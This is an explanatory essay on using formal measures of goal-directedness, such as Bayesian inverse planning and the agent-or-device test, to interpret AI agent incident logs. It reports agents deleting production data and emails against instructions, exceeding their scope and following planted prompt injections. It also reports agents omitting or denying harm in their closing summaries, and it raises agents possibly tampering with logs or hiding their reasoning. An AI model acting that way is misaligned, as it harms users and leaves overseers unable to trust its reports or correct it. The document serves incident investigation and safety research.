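# Formal measures of goal-directedness as evidence in AI incident investigations

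## Incident logs and the question a goal-directedness score must answer

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides which software tools to call, acts on the results, and repeats this until the task ends or something stops it. These agents delete files, log in to servers and send payments, and some have done damage. Investigators usually have an incident log, a time-ordered record of what the agent observed and did. They must use it to decide, among other things, whether the agent was pursuing a goal or malfunctioning.

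Several formal methods are meant to help with that decision. They measure goal-directedness, meaning how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues some goal. In Bayesian inverse planning, the analyst infers which goal would have made a planner act as the system did. The agent-or-device test compares how well goals and fixed input-output rules explain the behaviour. Maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better a goal predicts the behaviour than random choice does. Researchers have since built further scores specifically for language model agents. Each method turns behaviour into a number, and an investigator needs to know which question that number can be used to answer.

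### One set of actions, many causes

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's production database during a code freeze, a period in which the user had forbidden changes. No attacker was involved. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* that a deletion like this could result from carelessness in the model, excessive permissions or a misread task, and that each cause needs a different remedy. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists possible earlier causes, including poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in a document store and a recent model update.

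Wang and colleagues collected 253 reports of agent incidents from 2025 and 2026 and sorted them by root cause. Their scheme has separate categories for agents that followed text planted in a web page or email (prompt injection), acted on the wrong database or path, left their scope in pursuit of their goal, had an owner who meant harm, or ran on a platform that failed. Of the 72 incidents that caused harm in ordinary use, 62 involved no attacker. The most common causes were a wrong target (23 incidents) and high-impact actions that nobody had to confirm (21), while goal overreach accounted for 10. These counts are uncertain because language models assigned the labels, and when one of those models relabelled the 72 incidents blind, it assigned the same root cause to only 55. Sometimes the agent was not to blame. According to one headline, an AI agent deleted the finished season of a Swedish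 television show, but the broadcaster's own investigation attributed the loss to human error.

In other cases, models appear to have pursued goals of their own. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. The July 2026 attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face raised the suspicion that hundreds of agents at once were pursuing their own goals. METR warns that many of the 44 cases are hard to interpret because there is little public material on them.

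Accounts of an incident tend to run three questions together: who acted, whether the actions served a goal, and whose goal it was.

Actor attribution, or finding out who acted, depends on identities and permissions. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what a report on an agent security incident should record, including whether the agent ran under a user's identity, with that user's access, or under its own identity. Without that information, a login under an employee's name could be the employee's or the agent's. Another agent may also have passed on the task, so the problem may have started outside the system that issued the command.

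Goal-directedness scores bear only on whether an agent's actions served a goal, not on where that goal came from. An agent might read a planted instruction to copy a customer list to an outside address and carry it out in twenty well-chosen steps. Its behaviour would be strongly goal-directed, but the goal would be the attacker's. Another agent could take the same twenty steps after arriving at the same aim in its own reasoning, and a score computed from the steps alone would have to be the same for both.

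An agent that pursues a goal during a run may still cause harm without aiming at it. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the Replit incident offline, they gave the agent a bug to fix in a project whose test suite shared the production database. An agent that ran the tests to check its fix wiped 1,206 production records. The goal of fixing the bug predicts such a run rather well, including the step that wiped the records, but the deletion served no goal. Investigators therefore need to state which goal a goal-directedness score refers to before they can treat it as a finding.

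An incident can also involve both a malfunction and what looks like a goal. One email assistant in the same collection compressed its working memory, lost the user's instruction to suggest deletions without making them, and then deleted more than 200 messages. Losing the instruction was a malfunction, but the deletions still look like the pursuit of a tidy inbox. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the term "cognitive errors" both for overlooking a crucial piece of information and for taking up an undesirable task, such as manipulating a user into a purchase. That grouping is a reasonable way to organise repairs, but classifying an incident as a cognitive error does not establish whether the system was pursuing a goal.

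### What agent logs hold and what they omit

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) counts any record produced by using an AI system as a log. This includes the instructions and messages sent to the model, its replies and tool calls, what the tools returned (terminal output, error messages, web pages), and metadata such as timestamps. It often includes the model's written reasoning too. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) argues for keeping such records, partly because they let investigators connect an agent's behaviour to particular choices by its user.

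How much of a log an investigator needs depends on the question. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) divides a log into the inputs, the loop of steps in which the agent acts, and the outputs. The loop may be enough to show what an agent can do, but establishing that it cheated on its task also requires the full instructions and constraints. Investigators also need the prompts to determine whose goal the agent was pursuing, because a list of tool calls alone cannot show whether somebody asked for them. Outcomes alone are even less informative. In the paper's example, an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly produces the same outcome as an agent that never considered deceiving them.

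The inputs are the part most easily lost. They come from the user, the software around the model and the model's provider, and there may be no one who holds all of them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that a web page with planted instructions may have changed or vanished by the time anyone looks. Logs often omit the state of the tools too. Ezell and colleagues describe a browser agent whose saved screenshots may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data policy in an earlier session. Logs are also deleted over time. When their paper was written, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and approved customers could arrange for no storage at all.

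The law fills few of these gaps. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs and requires those logs to be retained for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues find that it prescribes no fields for tool calls, writes to the agent's memory or delegation between agents. The high-risk duties do not start until December 2027 and August 2028. Pustozerova and colleagues also worry that machines may have inconsistent clocks, which matters to any method that relies on the order of events, and that agents may tamper with their own logs. METR did not find an agent taking effective steps to erase evidence from its records in any of its 44 cases, though it cannot rule out worse incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

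Investigators should read an agent's written reasoning, which may state its aim before it acts, but they should not rely on it. Ezell and colleagues caution that the reasoning a model writes down does not always match the process that produced its actions, and that training against bad reasoning can teach a model to hide the behaviour. An agent's account after the fact is even weaker evidence. Wang and colleagues compared the closing messages of harmful sessions with the actual state of the files and found that Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 sessions, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49. Most formal measures use actions instead of written reasoning, which at least avoids this problem.

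A raw log records events such as a click at certain coordinates or a string sent to a port, while goal-directedness measures need a short list of meaningful actions, such as "approved the payment". Pustozerova and colleagues call this mismatch a semantic gap. Someone has to translate the events into actions, by hand or with software, before calculating a score, and different translations of the same events can yield different scores.

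### The intentional stance

All the measures derive from an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We can predict what a thing will do from physics and the thing's construction, which Dennett called the physical stance. Or we can take the intentional stance, in which we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its position and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. In Dennett's view, we are justified in attributing a goal to a thing when doing so helps us predict its behavior, whether or not it has an inner life.

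*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) illustrates the contrast with three cases taken or adapted from Dennett. Newton's laws directly give the parabola of a falling stone, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves its particular curve unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally short and predict equally well. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is simpler to describe by its goal. "It wants to win at Go" takes one line, whereas a mechanical description is a huge table of seemingly arbitrary numbers.

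These judgements depend on the observer. Someone who knows a script's source code can explain its behaviour without goals where an outsider needs them, so Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency relative. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same principle and makes goal-directedness a matter of degree. In its definition, a system is goal-directed toward something to the extent that its behaviour can be predicted by assuming it is optimising for that thing.

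Dennett also described a design stance, in which one predicts that a thing will do what its makers built it to do. Orseau and colleagues set it aside for simplicity. The omission matters for incident investigations because a malfunction is a departure from design, and a test that offers only "agent" and "device" cannot identify one. Such a test classifies a script as a device whether or not it is broken, and a confused agent as an agent.

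### The working vocabulary

The measures share a few concepts for turning the stance into a calculation. A night porter in an office building can illustrate most of them.

A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. Suppose that when a door is locked, the porter tries another key with probability 0.9 and otherwise walks on. This policy assigns a probability to any stretch of behaviour. If the porter meets three locked doors and tries a new key at each, the probability is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. The policy needs to predict only what the porter does, not which doors are locked. Similarly, an explanation of an incident log has to predict what the agent did, given the responses it received.

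A *utility function* represents a goal by ranking outcomes numerically. If a porter is after the safe, reaching it counts as 1 and everything else as 0, while if he is doing his rounds, each checked door counts as 1.

A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, models the world in which an agent acts. It specifies the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the utility received along the way. For the porter, a state might be the corridor he is in and the keys he holds. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters. Given an MDP and a utility function, one can calculate the best action in every state by working backwards from the outcomes. Orseau and colleagues do this for a triangle in a small grid, with a reward of 1 for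 reaching a balloon of a certain colour. When the agent cannot see the whole state, the model is a partially observable MDP. MacDermott and colleagues use an example in which a mouse can smell the direction of the cheese but does not know its own position in the grid.

Real agents do not always take the best action, and the *rationality parameter*, written β, says how reliably a modelled agent picks better actions over worse ones. In its usual form, the probability of an action *a* in situation *s* is

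$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\, U(a,s)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta\, U(a',s)}}$$

where *U*(*a*,*s*) is the utility to expect from the action. MacDermott and colleagues have a mouse choose between left and right, with utility +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. At β = 0 both directions are equally likely. At β = 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) the two exponentials are 2 and 0.5, so the mouse heads for the cheese with probability 2/2.5, or 80%. As β grows without limit, the mouse never misses. A clumsy agent with a goal and an agent with no goal thus become neighbours on one scale, which is convenient for the mathematics and awkward for an investigator who wants to tell them apart.

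The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. Suppose a porter trying to get into the safe would be in the accounts office at 3 a.m. on 60% of nights, and a porter on his rounds would be there on 5%. Finding him there gives a likelihood ratio of 12 in favour of the explanation that he was trying to get into the safe.

The probability that he is a thief also depends on what the investigator believed beforehand. By *Bayes' rule*, the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, here 12. If one porter in a hundred is after the safe, the odds rise from 1:99 to 12:99, a probability of about 11%. An investigator who began at even odds would end at 12:1, or 92%, on the same evidence. Neither figure means much if the porter had come about a burst pipe, because that explanation was not in the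 hypothesis space, the set of goals and non-goal explanations under consideration.

### An invented log

We can compare the methods on equal terms by applying each to the following made-up log, which is small enough to work through by hand.

A company runs an agent overnight to write a backup to a server. In the morning, the security staff find that it has logged in to machines that had no part in the job. The log covers eight steps. At each step, the agent sees the last response (OK or DENIED) and takes one of four actions: N (go to the next machine on the network), K (try the next key), W (write the backup) or X (stop and report). The investigators have used a map of the network to work out the single best action at each step for each of two suspected goals, which are reaching the credential store (the server that holds the company's passwords) and completing the assigned backup.

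| Step | Last response | Action taken | Best action for the credential store | Best action for the assigned backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OK | N | N | N |
| 2 | DENIED | K | K | X |
| 3 | OK | N | N | N |
| 4 | DENIED | K | K | X |
| 5 | OK | N | N | N |
| 6 | DENIED | K | N | X |
| 7 | OK | N | K | W |
| 8 | DENIED | K | K | X |

Each column gives the best action for the situation the agent was actually in at that step, even if its earlier actions had departed from that column. The agent's actions match the credential-store column at 6 of 8 steps (all but 6 and 7) and the backup column at 3 (steps 1, 3 and 5). An agent intent only on the backup would have stopped and reported at the first refusal, but this one tried a new key after every refusal.

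An investigator should hesitate before concluding from the table that the agent was after the passwords, because the agent didn't have the investigators' map and saw only OK and DENIED. The two mismatches might mean that the agent had no interest in the credential store, or that it was looking for the store without knowing the way. The log also contains no prompt or written reasoning, so even if investigators established that the actions served the goal of getting the passwords, they couldn't tell from the log whether that goal came from the model, a user or a planted instruction.

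The log can also be explained without a goal. The agent did N after every OK and K after every DENIED. A simple retry script, with one line to move on after a success and another to try the next key after a refusal, would produce the same log. This is a device hypothesis, which explains behaviour as a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs. It fits all eight steps, while the credential store hypothesis fits six. But anyone can write a script to fit a log that already exists, and how heavily an explanation should be penalised for that freedom is one of the main points on which the formal methods differ.

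## Bayesian inverse planning, from maze experiments to intrusion logs

Bayesian inverse planning infers a system's likely goal from its actions, whereas ordinary planning starts from a goal and works out which actions will achieve it. An analyst lists the goals the system might have had, works out how an agent with each goal would probably have acted, and finds which goal best predicts the logged actions. Cognitive scientists use the method to model how people guess what others are trying to do, and engineers use closely related methods to track robots and computer intruders.

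### From a list of goals to a probability

The calculation has four steps.

1. The analyst lists the candidate goals and gives each a prior probability, which says how plausible it was before anyone looked at the log.
2. For each goal, the analyst models the situation as a Markov decision process and calculates how good each action is in each state. The formula with the rationality parameter β turns those values into a policy that usually picks the better actions and sometimes doesn't.
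3. For each goal, the analyst looks up the probability that the policy gives to each logged action and multiplies these probabilities together. The product is the likelihood of the log under that goal.
4. The analyst applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each likelihood by the goal's prior and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

For a log of actions *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, taken in states *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the probability of a goal *G* is

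$$P(G \mid \text{log}) = \frac{P(G)\prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_G(a_t \mid s_t)}{\sum_{G'} P(G')\prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_{G'}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The denominator sums over only the listed goals, so their posterior probabilities add up to 1 even when every one of them predicts the log badly.

The modelled agent has to be able to make mistakes. If it planned perfectly, a single detour would permanently reduce the true goal's probability to zero. But if it is too erratic, every action is about equally likely under every goal, and the log provides almost no evidence about which goal the agent had.

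### What people infer from a dot in a maze

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested whether people reason this way. Sixteen participants watched short animations of a dot moving across a 17-by-9 grid towards one of three marked destinations, A, B and C. A wall stood in the way, with a gap in some mazes. The experimenters told participants that the dots were intelligent aliens, each heading for a goal. Each animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each destination was to be the dot's goal.

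When the dot went around a solid wall, people rated A and B about equally likely to be its goal, because the shortest paths to both ran around the wall. When the wall had a gap and the dot still went around, they rated B much less likely, since a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. The dot took the same path in both cases, so the ratings changed because the available alternatives did. An investigator reading an agent's log likewise needs to know what else the agent could have done. A login to a file server is weak evidence of interest in that server if every route to the assigned task ran through it.

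Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with four models. In the simplest, the dot has one fixed destination, and any detour counts as noise. In the second, the dot may switch to another destination after any step. In the third, it may have a subgoal, a point to visit on the way. The fourth is a rule of thumb that uses only the latest move and takes the dot's goal to be whatever it just moved towards.

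They then ran two more experiments. In one, 16 participants saw a longer stretch of the path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the other, 23 participants watched complete paths and predicted which way the same alien would go from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's judgements.

| Model | Current goal | Goal at an earlier point | Path from a new start |
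|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may switch | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The task in the middle column is the closest to an incident investigation, in which people look back over a record and ask what goal the agent had at an earlier moment. The model with one fixed goal did badly there because it must assign the same goal at every point along a path, while people's answers changed. If an agent worked on its backup until 3 a.m. and then searched for passwords, an analysis that allows only one goal would have to treat one of those phases as noise.

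The rule of thumb came close to the best model in the first two experiments because most of the paths were simple enough that the latest move pointed to the same goal as the whole path. In the first experiment, the rule clearly failed only in mazes with a gap, when the dot's recent steps fitted A and B equally. People remembered that the dot had gone around the wall and rated A nearly twice as likely as B, whereas the rule gave them about the same rating. An investigator who reads only the last few actions before the damage may therefore often reach the right answer, but will miss cases where the revealing step came early.

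Subgoals mattered in the third experiment, where some aliens made the same detour from several starting points. But Baker and colleagues warn that with enough subgoals, an analyst can explain any path perfectly. Bayes' rule offers some protection, because a goal with more parts starts with a lower prior and must predict the path better to compensate. One detour, like one odd login in a single log, rarely provides enough evidence to overcome the lower prior, but the same detour from several starting points can.

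The experimenters drew the paths themselves, so the correlations show that inverse planning reproduces the judgement of an attentive observer, not that the observer is right. This is still useful to an investigator, because the calculation makes explicit the assumptions that an observer makes silently. The best-fitting settings also varied with the question, so an investigator can't simply borrow them. In the first experiment, the model matched people best with a 25% chance of a goal switch after each step, and in the second with 65%. Baker and colleagues suggest that looking back over a path led people to infer changes of goal, which may have made them readier to expect such changes throughout.

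The experimenters also told the participants in advance that each dot was an agent with a goal. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their models share this assumption. They say that testing it would require adding models of inanimate and unintentional motion to the hypotheses and comparing them with the goal-based ones.

### Scoring the invented log

The backup agent's eight-step log shows how much depends on that addition. Suppose an agent pursuing a goal takes its best action with probability 0.75 and each of the other three actions with probability 1/12. This is cruder than the formula with β, which makes a slightly worse action more likely than a disastrous one, but it simplifies the arithmetic.

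The agent's actions matched the best action for reaching the credential store at six steps and missed at two. The likelihood of the log under that goal is

$$0.75^6 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{12}\right)^2 \approx 0.00124$$

The assigned backup matched at three steps and missed at five:

$$0.75^3 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{12}\right)^5 \approx 0.0000017$$

A match is nine times as probable as a particular miss, because 0.75 divided by 1/12 is 9. The credential store has three more matches than the backup, so the likelihood ratio is 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1. If the investigators considered the two goals equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the agent was seeking the passwords is 729/730, or 99.9%.

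Much of this apparently damning result comes from how badly the backup fits the log. An agent choosing among the four actions at random would produce the log with probability (1/4)⁸, or about 0.0000153, which is nine times the likelihood under the backup. The log is only 81 times as likely under the credential store as under random choice. If random choice is included and all three explanations have equal priors, the posterior probability of the credential store is 81/(81 + 1 + 1/9), or 98.6%.

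The retry script (N after every OK, K after every DENIED) matches at all eight steps. Under the same noise, its likelihood is 0.75⁸, or about 0.100, 81 times that of the credential store. The last column below adds the script to the list, again with equal priors.

| Explanation | Matches | Likelihood of the log | Two goals | With random choice | With the retry script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry script | 8 of 8 | 0.100 | – | – | 98.8% |
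| Credential store | 6 of 8 | 0.00124 | 99.9% | 98.6% | 1.2% |
| Random choice | – | 0.0000153 | – | 1.2% | 0.02% |
| Assigned backup | 3 of 8 | 0.0000017 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.002% |

The probability that the agent wanted the passwords in the credential store falls from 98.6% to 1.2% without any change in the log, because inverse planning only ranks the explanations it is given. The 98.6% figure holds only if one of those three explanations is true, so an investigator who reported it without listing them would mislead readers.

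The script's 98.8% deserves the same suspicion. The calculation treated a script written to fit the log as being as plausible beforehand as a goal the investigators had suspected from the start. The two explanations would end up equally probable only if the investigators had initially considered the credential-store goal 81 times as plausible as this particular script. The agent-or-device test deals with the problem by replacing the single script with a weighted family of scripts.

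The 81 comes entirely from steps 6 and 7, because the credential-store and script explanations predict the same actions at every other step. At those two steps, the "best action" for reaching the credential store comes from the investigators' map, which the agent didn't have. An intruder searching for the credential store without a map might well move on whenever it got into a machine and try another key whenever a key failed, exactly as the script does. If the investigators modelled that intruder instead, the two explanations would fit the log equally well.

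Baker and colleagues' models assume that the dot moving through the maze can see all of it. They sketch an extension in which the observer infers the agent's beliefs along with its goal, using a partially observable Markov decision process. They did not build it for that study, partly because exact planning in such models takes too much computation. An investigator of a real incident will usually have to infer beliefs too, since agents routinely act on systems they have only partly seen.

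Goal switching would not make the credential store a plausible goal here. At steps 6 and 7, the agent's action matches neither goal's column, so a model in which the agent alternates between the two goals would predict the log no better.

The result also depends on the noise level, which nobody has measured. The credential store happens to predict the log best at 0.75, the value used here, because the agent matched that column at six of the eight steps. If a goal-seeker took its best action only half the time, the store's share in the last column would be 9.9%. If it did so nine times out of ten, the share would be 0.1%. The script's share is much larger in both cases, but the store's share varies about seventyfold.

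### Goal recognition on intrusion data

Security researchers worked on a similar problem long before AI agents could log in to computer systems. The problem, which they call plan recognition or goal recognition, is to infer what someone is trying to do from a partial record of their actions. Intrusion records are usually partial because intruders hide their activity.

Geib and Goldman (2001), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents*, set out to handle actions missing from the record. Their program uses a plan library, a set of recipes for reaching each goal. To steal data, a hacker must scan the system, break in, obtain administrator rights, copy the data and then cover the traces. To vandalise a website, the hacker scans, breaks in, changes the page and covers the traces. A third goal is to gather information. The program generates the sequences of actions that fit both the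 library and the record, then works out which goals could explain them.

The library lets an analyst infer missing actions from later actions or from their effects. If the record shows that someone obtained administrator rights but doesn't show a break-in, one must have happened earlier, because the recipe requires it. If the event logs have vanished, someone must have deleted them, even if nobody saw it happen. The second inference is useful because the effects of an action are often harder to hide than the action itself.

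In the worked example, the record consists of a break-in and a report of deleted logs, and the analyst allows for up to three unseen actions. Two are needed to make sense of the record, a scan before the break-in and a clean-up before the report, which leaves room for one more. The program finds nine possible sequences. One contains no further action and fits either theft or vandalism. Four contain a second scan, which would mean that the hacker was pursuing two goals at once. Two fit only theft and two only vandalism. Theft and vandalism are equally likely overall, which seems right for such a thin record.

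An AI agent's log may also have gaps for more ordinary reasons, such as poor logging or routine deletion, and the same reasoning can fill some of them. If a file has disappeared and the log contains no command to delete it, the log is probably missing a command. But the program attributes every missing step to the one agent it observes. On a shared server, another process or a person could have deleted the file, so investigators need to establish who or what deleted it before they add the step to the agent's record.

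Misleading records are harder to handle, because Geib and Goldman assume that every recorded action happened, and in the recorded order. They concede that this assumption must be questioned when the opponent is hostile, and they suggest adding a standard model of noisy observations, but they leave that as an extension. They also don't report any tests on real intrusions. In *Recognizing Plan/Goal Abandonment* (2003), they later took up the related problem of agents that give up a plan partway.

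A plan library contains only the recipes that somebody thought to write down. In 2010, Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner proposed a method that uses planning software instead. For each candidate goal, the software finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions and the cheapest plan that doesn't. If *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of these two plans, the likelihood of the observed actions *O* under the goal *G* is

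$$P(O \mid G) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta (c_1 - c_2)}}$$

Suppose that the shortest route to the credential store takes six steps with the logins in the record and eight without them. With β = 1, the likelihood of those logins is 0.88. If reaching the backup would take nine steps with the logins and five without them, the likelihood is 0.018. The logins are then about 49 times as likely if the agent's goal was the credential store as if it was the backup. The difference in steps measures how far out of its way the agent would have had to go, which is also what people noticed when the dot did not use the gap in the wall.

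The analyst needs a model of the network to calculate these costs. Security teams often have one in the form of an attack graph, a chart of the weaknesses that let an intruder move from one machine to the next. Mirsky and colleagues developed goal recognition algorithms for such graphs in 2019. In the invented log, the investigators' map serves as the model of the network.

These methods help an analyst infer what an attacker wants, but they assume there is an attacker. Geib and Goldman's library contains only a hacker's goals, so an administrator who scanned a server, logged in and cleared out old logs would be classified as a thief or a vandal. Kichkaylo, Ryutov and colleagues (2010), in *Planning to Discover and Counteract Attacks*, likewise describe the security analyst's job as searching the collected intelligence for evidence of an adversary's intent. *Detecting and tracking hostile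 plans in the Hats world* is closer to an incident investigator's position, because its task is to find a few covert hostile agents in a large and mostly harmless simulated population.

An investigator could write a library for AI agents. It should include the assigned task, the assigned task done by forbidden means, and faults such as a loop that keeps retrying. Without entries for faults, the calculation would attribute a goal to every malfunction.

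### Changing goals, unknown noise and goals written as programs

Recent methods relax some of the assumptions behind the calculations above. Yin, Lu and Mou (2025), in *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics*, track a moving target, such as a drone, whose destination may change without warning. They also don't assume that they know how directly it flies. In their model, the probability of a move depends on the detour it involves:

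$$\text{detour} = \text{cost of the move} + \text{cost from there to the goal} - \text{cost from the old position to the goal}$$

A move along the shortest path has zero detour and is the most probable. A parameter that plays the same role as β controls how sharply the probability falls as the detour grows.

Before each observation, the algorithm shifts some probability from each goal to the others in case the agent has changed its goal. After the observation, it raises the probability of the goals that predicted the move well and updates its estimate of the noise. Yin and colleagues tested it in simulations and on a flying robot and a four-legged robot. They report that it clearly outperformed versions that adapt only to changes of goal, only to the noise, or to neither.

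But the "unknown" goal in their title always comes from a fixed list of candidates. The analyst supplies both the list and the rates at which the target might switch between candidates. The algorithm can detect that a drone has turned from the first hangar to the second, but not that it is heading for a place that isn't on the list.

Treating the noise as unknown would improve the analysis of incident logs, because there is seldom a good basis for a value such as 0.75. For the invented log, one can average over all values from 0 to 1, assuming they were equally likely beforehand. The log then favours the credential store over the backup by 54 to 1 instead of 729 to 1, and the script over the credential store by 252 to 1 instead of 81 to 1. The script gains because it never misses, so values at which mistakes are rare favour it. With all four explanations included, the credential store's share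 is 0.4%.

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, do without the list of goals. They argue that much everyday behaviour follows routines, such as waiting for a green light and then crossing, and that an observer can predict it without inferring anyone's goals. Their system, ROTE, prompts a language model with a record of an agent's behaviour to write many short Python programs that could have produced it, then weights the programs using Bayes' rule. The action a program predicts gets probability 1 − ε, and the other actions share ε equally. With four actions and ε = 0.25, this is the noise rule used on the invented log.

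The tests of ROTE used a grid world, where agents' behaviour ranged from patrolling to searching for all the green blocks, and a simulator of household robots. In the reported results, ROTE predicted actions up to 50% more accurately than the alternatives. One of these used a language model to suggest goals and beliefs, then applied inverse planning to them. ROTE also predicted human players' actions about as well as other people did.

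Short programs predict behaviour well, but a log that fits one, such as the retry script, doesn't show that the agent had no goal. ROTE prompts the language model to assume a simple deterministic program even when the observed agent was planning towards a goal, and the programs still predict well. One of the paper's examples is a program that picks up toys and puts them on chairs. Most people would call that a goal, and the program describes someone pursuing it.

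ROTE makes it easier to generate non-goal explanations before anyone has settled on an explanation. An investigator could ask a language model for fifty programs that fit the log and check whether the short ones name a target, such as the credential store, or only react to OK and DENIED. The list would then be limited by what the model generated rather than by what the investigator suspected.

### How much of the path one needs to see

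Someone usually stops an agent once its behaviour looks wrong, so the log may end before the agent reaches its goal. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters, using simulated pedestrians who walk to one of 24 destinations by nearly the shortest path. It reveals each walk bit by bit and compares a neural network with a version of inverse planning that sets its priors from each pedestrian's earlier trips. The inverse planner's model of movement was also close to the simulator's, so Doering and colleagues treat its accuracy as roughly the best achievable.

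| Share of the path seen | Inverse planning | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30.2% | 31.7% |
| 50% | 34.8% | 36.3% |
| 60% | 38.1% | 40.6% |
| 90% | 67.7% | 58.5% |
| 100% | 93.1% | 55.6% |

The figures give how often each method's top choice was the true destination. Guessing at random would be right about 4% of the time, and always picking the pedestrian's most frequent destination 12.3% of the time. Both methods clearly extract something from half a path, yet their top choice is still wrong nearly two times out of three. Inverse planning becomes reliable only when the pedestrian has practically arrived. (The network's small drop at the end comes from the way it averages over the steps, which dilutes the final one.)

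These conditions were favourable because the true destination was always on the list, each pedestrian had one goal per walk, and nobody took a deliberately deceptive route. An investigator with half a log and an incomplete list of goals should expect to do worse, unless the candidate goals require very different actions early in the log.

The invented log illustrates that exception. After four of its eight steps, the likelihood ratio favors the credential store over the backup by 81 to 1, because an agent intent on the backup would have stopped at the first refusal. The same four steps can't distinguish an agent seeking the credential store from one running the retry script, because both explanations predict the same actions until step 6. A longer log helps only if it includes steps at which the rival explanations predict different actions.

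Doering and colleagues also tried to recover their pedestrians' mistaken beliefs. Some pedestrians wrongly thought that certain places were closed and so went elsewhere. The network classified 76.1% of places correctly as believed open or closed, but most places were open, which made a high score easier to reach. On the mistaken beliefs alone, its F1 score was 33.3%, where 100% would mean it found every one and raised no false alarms. That is a poor result for incident work, where mistaken beliefs matter a great deal. In the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, a wrong target was the most common cause of harm when no attacker was involved. If an agent mistakes a production database for a test copy and deletes it efficiently, it will look as if it wanted the production data gone to an analyst who assumes it knew what it was deleting.

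## The agent-or-device test

Inverse planning rated the retry script a far better explanation than any goal, but someone had written that script to fit the log. The agent-or-device test of Orseau and colleagues accounts for this by comparing a family of possible goals with a family of input-output rules. A rule that fits perfectly gets only limited credit if it is one of many the analyst could have picked. The test gives a probability that the system is an agent.

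### Two families of explanations

The test treats a system as something that receives an input *x* at each step and returns an output *y*. In the backup agent's log, the inputs are the responses OK and DENIED, and the outputs are the four actions.

A device is a rule that gives the probability of each output, given what has happened so far. The analyst assigns each device *d* a weight *w*, with all the weights adding up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the devices' likelihoods:

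$$M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_d w_d\, d(y \mid x)$$

Statisticians call such an average a mixture. With 16 possible scripts weighted equally, the one that predicts the log perfectly contributes only a sixteenth of its likelihood to the average.

The agent half of the test is inverse planning, with a similar average over utility functions *u*:

$$M_g(y \mid x) = \sum_u w_u\, \pi_u(y \mid x)$$

Orseau and colleagues use a simpler model of mistakes than the one with β. Their agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the remaining actions at random. They then average over all error rates from 0 to 1, treating them as equally likely. If there are *A* possible actions, only one of them is best at each step, and the agent took it at *m* of *T* steps, the average is

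$$\pi_u = \left(\frac{1}{A-1}\right)^{T-m} \times \frac{1}{T+1} \times \binom{T}{m}^{-1}$$

The first factor spreads each miss over the *A* − 1 wrong actions. The other two come from averaging over the error rates.

Finally, the test gives the two mixtures equal prior probabilities of ½. The halves cancel in Bayes' rule, which leaves

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{log}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

The equal prior is a convention, and investigators with a better estimate of the prior odds can multiply the test's odds by it. As in inverse planning, the two probabilities add up to 1 even if neither family explains the log.

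### Experiments with a triangle in a grid

Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent mixture contains four equally weighted goals, one for each balloon.

A device in this world reacts to a context, which consists of what is in front of the triangle (a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons) and the direction of its last move. That makes 24 contexts, and about 280 trillion ways to assign one move to each. Instead of listing them, Orseau and colleagues give each context its own unknown probabilities for the four moves and average over all the possibilities. For a context that occurs *n* times, with action *i* taken *n*ᵢ times, the likelihood is

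$$\frac{(A-1)!\,\prod_i n_i!}{(n+A-1)!}$$

The device mixture is the product of these terms over all contexts. With four actions, the first action in any context has probability 1/4, because the formula has no earlier actions in that context to use. If the system repeats that action each time the context recurs, its probability rises to 2/5, then 1/2, then 4/7. The device hypothesis therefore gains support only when a situation recurs and the system reacts to it in the same way.

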